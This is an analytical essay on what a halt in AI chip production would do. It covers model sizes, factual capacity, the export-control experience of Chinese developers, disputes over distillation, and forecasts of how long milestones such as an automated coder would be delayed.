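OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion and GPT-4 probably had about 1.8 trillion. Erdil estimated that the leading models of late 2024 were far smaller than GPT-4, with around 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He inferred these unpublished sizes from speed and price. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. He said his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

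Erdil attributed the shift to smaller models partly to rapidly growing demand, which rewarded both overtraining and distillation. Developers had also learned from the Chinchilla results that their earlier models were too large for their training data. Reasoning models and synthetic data then gave them more reasons to generate tokens cheaply. Developers can make the Chinchilla correction only once, and Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

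Open models, whose sizes are public, have grown about tenfold in total parameters since the end of 2024, while the calculation per token has fallen. The best ones then had 70 billion and 123 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about one in thirty, or roughly 33 billion, less than half as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that it overtook.

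The closed models seem to have grown as well, though the evidence is poor. Bojie Li estimated their sizes from how many obscure factual questions they answer correctly. The first version of his paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that his code scored small models too generously and that over 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

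Bojie Li's method is also less reliable for cautious models. His estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, but he doesn't think the models shrank that much. The later versions decline to answer more often, which his test counts as not knowing. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gives a speculative estimate of 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the memory of Google's chips.

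Over a longer period, flagship sizes may have changed little. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm Omdia, which estimates that parameter counts have grown only about 5% a year since 2021.

Prices and test scores are even weaker evidence of model size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but it attributes this to competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. This may be why Gundlach and colleagues found that models at a fixed price were catching up with the leading models while models of a fixed size were not. A small gap in ability also doesn't imply a small gap in size. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points on its capabilities index and GPT-6 Astra 166, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either.

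The chip shortage of 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether scarce chips make models smaller. Broadband Breakfast reported in April that the price of computing time on Nvidia chips had risen about 48% over the preceding months, that OpenAI had scaled back its video generator Sora to free up compute, and that Anthropic's customers were hitting usage limits. Developers rationed access and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not shrink their flagship models. But they knew more chips were coming, and might have chosen differently if they had expected none.

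### How many facts fit in a model?

Facts take up space in a model because it can't derive them by reasoning. A model that reasons well can work out the product of two numbers, but it has to store the year in which National Pingtung University of Education opened (1940, according to Li's test). Information theory measures this space in *bits*, each of which can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one year out of about 500 possibilities takes 9 bits.

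Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts and found that they could recall at most about 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. Their GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment, so the number depends on the set-up. But in all three studies, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

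A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, and at 0.8 bits about 0.8 gigabytes. If a typical fact takes 50 bits, including the bits that identify its subject, 2 gigabytes would hold 320 million facts. A trillion-parameter model has room for 125 times as many.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real models, including those with 8 billion parameters, fall far short of this because they also use their parameters for language and reasoning, and because web text repeats famous facts constantly but mentions most others only a few times. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes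 through the data.

Developers can make better use of a small model's storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model stores much more knowledge if each training document starts with the name of its website, such as wikipedia.org, because it learns which sources are rich in facts. This should help a small model reach its storage limit, but it doesn't raise that limit.

Bojie Li's results show that smaller models lose obscure facts first. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, so going from a trillion parameters to 8 billion would lower it by about 33 points. The drop would be only about 15 points on the easiest questions, which even a model with half a billion parameters can usually answer, but over 60 on moderately obscure ones. Even for prominent places and institutions, models were worse at details, giving the right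 name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%.

The size estimates from this test are unreliable, but the evidence that factual recall at a given size hasn't improved is much stronger. It comes from 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn an earlier version of the finding by controlling for developer and model family, excluding reasoning versions and changing the scoring, but the result held each time. They object only to Li's claim that it disproves the densing law, which doesn't concern rare facts.

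### Long tasks

Small models may also fall further behind large models on long tasks than short tests suggest. Erdil expected them to lose coherence over long contexts and to miss more complex patterns in hard problems. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the success rate on a task with several steps by raising the success rate for one step to the power of the number of steps. In their calculations, the more steps a task has, the longer large models keep their lead.

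For example, a large model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, while a small model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes it in only 5%. On an ordinary benchmark with one-step questions, their scores would differ by just two points. The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that any error ruins the task, since agents can notice mistakes and fix them. But a model that makes more errors may also be worse at finding them, and every correction takes more tokens.

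### Five ways to make up for a small size

A model can look facts up, which is called *retrieval*, instead of storing them in its parameters. This works well for rare facts, but it takes compute. A model with 8 billion parameters that reads 5,000 tokens of search results and writes a 500-token answer uses 8.8 × 10¹³ FLOP. A 70-billion-parameter model that already stores the answer needs only 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write it. The small model still has some advantage, because chips process a long input faster than they write an output of the same length. But it also has to detect that it lacks a fact, search for the right thing and identify a reliable source.

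Small models could also reason for longer. A model a tenth the size can write ten times as many tokens with the same compute, which helps with problems that it can solve in steps. Longer reasoning helps little with factual questions. In 30 pairs of models that Bojie Li tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, with no gain on the most obscure questions. Reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't add new ones. If Erdil is right, small models also benefit less from each further increase in reasoning.

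Mixture-of-experts models can take up more memory without needing more calculation per token. Li found that a model's total parameters predict its factual knowledge better than the parameters it uses per token, which makes sense if the experts store different facts. This design suits a developer with fixed chips because it saves calculation and uses memory that would otherwise be empty. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up a terabyte, so one copy needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips have to exchange data for every token, which is slow unless they have very fast connections. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks has 14 terabytes of memory and much better connections between its chips. A halt would hurt owners of older chips more because they couldn't upgrade to such racks.

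*Quantisation* rounds a finished model's parameters to fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The model also writes text faster, even on chips that can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, because the chip usually spends more time reading parameters from memory than calculating with them. Allen-Zhu and Li still measured 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after rounding to 8 bits. But a 4-bit parameter can hold at most 4 bits of knowledge, so if the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured apply to real models, rounding much below 4 bits would erase knowledge.

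Finally, a developer can keep several models and use *routing* to send each request to the smallest one that can handle it. If a small model needs a tenth of the large model's compute and can handle 80% of requests, perfect routing cuts total compute to 28% of what the large model would use alone. Trying the small model first and passing its failures to the large one uses 30%. Both figures assume the system can tell hard requests from easy ones, or good answers from bad ones. When it gets this wrong, the user may get a worse answer, often without knowing it.

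### A developer's models after one, three and five years

A hypothetical developer illustrates how these choices might fit together if production of new chips ended. It starts with a million H100-equivalents and uses half of them for inference, at 20% utilisation. Its flagship model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them per token, so the inference chips can serve 30 billion tokens a minute. Each year, 5% of the chips fail. Demand grows by 50% a year, which is slow by recent standards because the developer has raised its prices.

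| | At the halt | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for inference | 500,000 | 475,000 | 429,000 | 387,000 |
| Tokens served per minute | 30 billion | 45 billion | 101 billion | 228 billion |
| Average parameters used per token | 100 billion | 63 billion | 25 billion | 10 billion |

The average falls tenfold in five years, though better software would make the drop smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but some of that difference probably came from newer chips. If better software alone let the same chips serve 20% more tokens each year, the average in year five would be 25 billion.

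After one year, the developer is finishing the largest training run it will ever do. With six times the compute of its last run, a balanced model would use about 250 billion parameters per token. Because this model takes so much compute to run, the developer sells little access to it and mainly uses it to distill smaller models. The old flagship still serves 40% of the tokens, and a distilled model that uses 39 billion parameters serves the rest. Customers notice the higher prices and usage limits more than any drop in quality.

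By year three, training runs have stopped growing. The flagship model serves a tenth of the tokens, and the everyday model uses 17 billion parameters per token. If reasoning ability per parameter has doubled once a year, far more slowly than the densing law implies, the everyday model reasons better than the flagship did when hardware stopped growing. The developer keeps about 500 billion parameters in memory for the everyday model so that it retains a fair amount of knowledge, and uses retrieval for recent events.

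In year five, the everyday model uses only 5.5 billion parameters per token. Even with 30 times as many in memory, it can store only about a twelfth as many facts as the flagship. It answers most questions about mathematics and programming well, but it has to search for many details that earlier models stored, and reading the results uses some of the capacity in the table. Long projects still go to the flagship, which serves only 5% of the tokens but uses half of the inference chips.

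## What has happened to Chinese developers with restricted access to chips?

China's AI developers are the nearest real case to a hardware halt, though not a very close one. Since October 2022, American export controls have kept them from legally buying the best AI chips, while their American competitors have bought more every year. In a true halt, developers' stock of chips would shrink, but China's has kept growing. Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, smuggled them, rented them abroad and made their own. Tencent's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was 84.7 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. So the case mostly shows how developers cope with fewer and worse chips than their competitors have.

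### Four years of tighter rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, first restricted China's access to advanced chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that calculates about as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS restricted the H800 too. It also stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through their foreign affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

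The 2023 rules didn't clearly forbid Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres serving Chinese customers, and probably also to smuggling.

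BIS's rule restricting the rentals, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

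The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it calculates with. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one.

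At 30% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 months. That is around twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model in 2024. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 70 years. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips for many experiments, but not for the largest training runs.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS will decide case by case. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.) BIS also claims that its earlier rules covered data centres where Chinese companies used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation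 should report themselves. That gives data centres a reason to drop Chinese customers without waiting for a licence decision.

### How DeepSeek-V3 got by with few chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known result from the years of restrictions. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, about 11 times as much. Josephson credits DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, mixed-precision training and multi-head latent attention.

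The first of these can explain nearly all of the difference. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed roughly one-eleventh (37/405) as much computation.

*Mixed-precision training*, in this case mostly with 8-bit numbers, can double the speed of the multiplication. But if V3 needed one-eleventh as much calculation and one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's model, DeepSeek got no more work out of each chip-hour than Meta, which used 16-bit numbers. The faster multiplication probably only made up for the H800's slower connections and the extra communication between experts.

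*Multi-head latent attention* saves memory. As a language model writes, it refers back to a set of numbers stored in memory for each earlier token. With V3's dimensions, a standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 and reconstructs what it needs from that. This helps most when the model is generating text, because the saved memory lets each chip handle longer texts or more users at once. It probably did little to reduce the cost of V3's pre-training.

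DeepSeek looks somewhat better compared with Llama than it would compared with a more efficient American model. Meta had chosen not to use a mixture-of-experts design for Llama, although Google had published a language model with one years earlier. Josephson also notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods were scale-dependent. DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit from them, but a developer with far fewer might not have.

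The 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the run that produced the released model. At $2 an hour they would cost about $5.6 million, which many people mistook for the cost of developing V3. Neither figure includes the compute DeepSeek needed beforehand to test its design, its 8-bit training and its data on other models. The chip-hours can be compared with those of Llama's final run, but they are a poor guide to how much hardware a developer needs.

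If final runs took about the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax (12% and 23% of spending), DeepSeek used 12 to 23 million chip-hours in total. That is equivalent to about 1,400 to 2,600 chips running for a year, still a very small number compared with OpenAI's fleet.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put Chinese models between three and seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI has estimated that open models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, trail by about three to four months. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites two more estimates. Mozilla put open models three to six months behind in September 2026, and Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's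 Claude Opus 5.5.

These estimates compare different models on different tests, so they can't show whether the gap has been growing. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap, since open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Still, a lag of months is short after four years of export controls. At its recent pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises 7 or 8 points in six months. On the two slopes discussed earlier, a developer using the same methods with a third to a seventh of the training compute would score that much lower.

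In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could reach nine months if American companies keep Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. It didn't say who made this projection. The article also compares scores on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and the new ones put Chinese models slightly further behind.

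Slower releases alone could produce an average lag of nine months. Suppose a developer's new models are always three months behind the frontier at release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine.

### Delays since the new rule

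Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the new rule would probably slow the development of the company's next model. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) adds that Tencent faces limits on both the computing power it rents and what it owns. Lau also said that the company's training and inference were becoming much more efficient every year.

Tencent expects little damage to its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. Its chief strategy officer said the company's more efficient models needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Chinese chips are already good enough for much of the inference, so the shortage affects training first. In a worldwide halt to hardware growth, inference would compete with training for the same fixed stock of chips.

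The reports about smaller developers come from unnamed sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, says that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but that the release could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The new rule had only just taken effect, so it can't explain why Z.ai missed the November date. One of the sources partly blames better safeguards against distillation.

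Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a good example of progress without a larger model.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has more to lose because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months, and The Business Times reports that it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. In that case, the next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

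Losses on this scale would affect developers very unevenly. If every Chinese developer lost a quarter of its training compute, the two ECI slopes would imply a drop of only one or two points, or about a month of progress. Moonshot expects a much longer delay because overseas chips make up a much larger share of its supply, and chips in China couldn't replace them.

Larger companies have more chips available to them. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, according to an article from The Economist republished by Hindustan Times. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, but its chief executive has warned that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

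### The dispute over distillation

American developers say that some of China's progress comes from distilling their models without permission. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That is about 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill its R1 model into smaller ones, though some of the exchanges may not have been used for training. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

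Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and credits original changes to the model's architecture instead. Those changes could have improved the model even if Moonshot also trained it on Claude's answers. Several other leading Chinese developers also deny that their progress comes from distillation.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their data, but some evidence comes from other sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other American models, according to a brief summary in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. A person familiar with Moonshot also told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company down, and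 that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If that's right, distilling the protected models had been helping Moonshot.

It's hard to say how valuable distillation has been to Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking it mainly affects post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models. He expects the limits on overseas computing to greatly affect the pre-training of the flagships. If he is right, distillation explains part of how Chinese developers kept up between large training runs, but they still needed many chips for the runs.

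### Would a worldwide halt look the same?

Chinese developers have had much more computing power than the export controls were supposed to allow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times. Without these two sources, China would have had about 55% as much compute. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, losing the rest would set it back roughly eight months. In a worldwide halt, nobody could rent or smuggle additional chips from a country where supply was still growing, so judging a halt by China's experience would underestimate its effects.

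China's growing chip industry biases the lesson in the same direction. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. These shares would rise even if Chinese production stood still while imports fell. The chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit numbers, against 35 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. But even slow chips add to China's stock, and there would be no new chips if production stopped everywhere.

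The most important difference from a worldwide halt is probably that Chinese developers could learn from a frontier that kept advancing. American companies with more compute showed which capabilities were possible, and their published research and models' answers made those capabilities easier to reproduce. If Chinese models stay six months behind American ones, they are improving equally fast, but some of that improvement depends on American companies' growing stock of chips. If hardware stopped growing everywhere, the leading developers would have nobody ahead of them to learn from.

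In other ways, China's experience makes a worldwide halt in hardware growth look harder on developers than it would be, because Chinese developers have to compete with companies that can still expand. Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek aren't profitable and need new models to attract investors, and a Shanghai investor warned in the Economist article that engineers may follow the computing power abroad. If hardware stopped growing in every country, money and engineers would have no better-supplied place to go.

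Chinese developers also lose time switching to Huawei's chips, because they have to adapt their software and learn to keep long training runs stable on the new systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether this works. A worldwide halt would let developers keep the chips they already know.

Chinese developers have also had much less compute to work with than leading American ones. China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 was a tenth, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI had by itself. If hardware stopped growing, a leading American developer would start with larger models and more chips for experiments, and could use methods that only work at a scale smaller developers can't reach.

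China's chip shortage is also partly its government's choice. The United States has approved Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, but Beijing has effectively blocked imports to make companies buy Chinese chips. Many H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage became too severe, whereas developers would have no such reserve if hardware stopped growing worldwide.

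I would expect the first group of biases to outweigh the second, mainly because of the advancing frontier.

 

If BIS refuses most of the licences due by February 2027, Moonshot will lose most of its best chips at once, which will be a harder test than any so far. But it could still learn from whatever Google and Meta release next.

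## How much delay do forecasting models predict?

Chinese developers could always learn from new advances at the frontier, so we can't tell from their experience how long a worldwide halt would delay AI. Researchers have to rely on forecasting models for that, and the delays they predict range from about a year to decades. Some of the forecasts concern a slowdown and others a complete stop. They also make different assumptions about how much algorithms depend on compute and how close the important milestones are.

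### The slowdown that CSET expected in 2022

Forecasters have for years expected compute growth to slow. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined a trend that OpenAI researchers had described in 2018, in which the compute for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. At 2021 cloud prices, a run on this trend would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

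The trend had already broken by 2021. The compute used by the largest run doubled about ten times in the three years before 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. Growth after that was slower but still very fast. Grok 4, from 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, which is growth of just over fourfold a year. On the old trend, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used roughly 1,000 times as much as Grok 4.

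Lohn and Musser were right that 11.5-fold growth couldn't last, but growth didn't come close to stopping. Developers kept scaling up and reached the $400 million run about three years later than the old trend implied, probably with GPT-4.5. CSET had expected researchers to turn from ever larger runs towards better algorithms and more specialised systems. Developers have also moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones, although Lohn and Musser thought that chips could gain little more speed from lower precision.

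Their forecast covered only compute, not how much later any particular capability would arrive. Estimating that delay also requires knowing how capabilities respond when compute growth slows.

### What happens when budgets stop rising?

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the cost of a *training system*, meaning all the chips and buildings a developer uses for one training run. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The system planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, for 2026 was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips. Its total speed would be about 160 times that of GPT-4's system, or 3.55-fold growth a year.

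Only about 1.4-fold of that yearly growth comes from better performance per dollar. Most of the rest comes from bigger budgets, with the cost of a system rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost just about plausible, and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. If spending levels off after 2028, compute will grow only 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

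This is close to flat spending, which is a milder constraint than flat production. The date of the second 2,000-fold increase depends on how fast spending grows, and would be around 2045 if budgets rose by 10% a year. Chip sellers might have to accept lower profits once demand stopped growing, which Nesov calculates could bring the date forward by at most about three years. But chipmakers with flat revenue would have less money for research, so even the 1.4-fold improvement might not last.

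The lead times discussed earlier could slow compute growth before budgets do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion data centre, which Meta expects to finish in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting the project.

Nesov also expects each increase in compute to achieve less after 2030, because developers will run out of text. Very sparse mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 seem to need about six times as many tokens per active parameter as ordinary models. A balanced run on the 2028 system would therefore need around 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion tokens would have to repeat them 14 times. In one study that Nesov cites, repeating text up to five times was nearly as good as using new text, and repeating it up to 15 times was still somewhat useful.

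His most pessimistic scenario, in which AI takes decades to reach crucial abilities, also requires reinforcement learning to stop adding new abilities. He wrote this in 2025, when he had few reasoning models to judge by. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, so an early limit on what reinforcement learning can add looks less likely now.

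Capabilities wouldn't slow as soon as compute did. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that developers need time to learn how to use larger systems well, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032. The commenter also guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

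We can check that guess with the idea-production equation. With constant research effort, the growth rate halves after 1/(β × g) years, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and g is the initial growth rate. If algorithms start out improving threefold a year, the halving takes 11 months for β = 1 and 22 months for β = 0.5. A delay of two to three years corresponds to a β between about 0.3 and 0.45, which is rather optimistic about the supply of ideas. But the commenter has a reason for optimism: companies that aren't constantly expanding could learn to use their existing staff and chips better.

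### If time horizons grow in step with compute

METR measures AI agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

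Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much of that growth would survive if compute grew more slowly. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute (training compute × algorithmic efficiency).
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experimental compute is the only input that matters. After a transition period, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
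3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, so both grow as fast as the total.
4. Total research compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. A given percentage increase in effective compute must therefore have had the same percentage effect on the time horizon throughout.

Together, these steps give a simple rule:

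future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its rate would halve and time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and his co-authors tested the fourth step on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so plotting log time horizon against log compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. The team had 30 data points, most of them time horizons inferred from scores on other benchmarks. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906).

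The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its Llama models of all sizes on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the compute that a balanced run would need to reach the same loss, and R² rose to 0.949. The adjusted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

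This is decent evidence that time horizons depend on training compute in a regular way, at least in two families. But it doesn't test the second step, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone, because algorithms don't change within a family. The second step matters more for the forecast, because if researchers could keep improving algorithms at the same rate without more compute, a compute slowdown would remove only the direct contribution of larger training runs.

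Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper at its past rate, and that growth would continue after 2030 at its 2029–2030 pace. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it would reach the one-month horizon seven years later than on the historical trend.

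The difference comes from how much of the journey happens before the slowdown. A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon, so it has more doublings to go before it reaches a month, and more of them fall in the slow years. The same logic gives a rough rule for any constant slowdown:

delay = years left on the old trend × (slowdown factor − 1)

A milestone comes three years late if progress slows to half its speed three years before the milestone was due, and six months late if the slowdown starts six months before.

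The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen chart could reflect declining returns to compute, not just a side effect of the training data. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that returns decline as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference. With researchers included, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

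The model assumes that only experimental compute limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins, if one does. Their trend data also end in 2025, and METR has since measured time horizons doubling faster than every seven months. With faster growth before 2028, AI would pass more of the milestones before the slowdown, and the delays would be shorter.

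The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of a slowdown in compute growth, so it doesn't directly cover a complete halt. Taken literally, the rule gives no growth in time horizons if compute stops growing, but it ignores the transition period. The earlier calculation for constant research effort covers that period. With β = 1, algorithms become 4.3 times as efficient in three years, which would make the time horizon only about 1.9 times as long, compared with 35 times as long on the seven-month trend.

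### Why the date of the halt matters so much

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model in which AI speeds up its own development. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts when two main milestones will be reached: an *automated coder*, which can do all of a developer's programming, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, the model predicts an automated coder in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later.

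If training and experimental compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, and the remaining three years or so of progress take about four times as long. If they stop growing at the start of 2029 instead, it arrives in March 2031, only about a year late. Getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes about four years with the 2029 halt and well over five with the 2027 halt.

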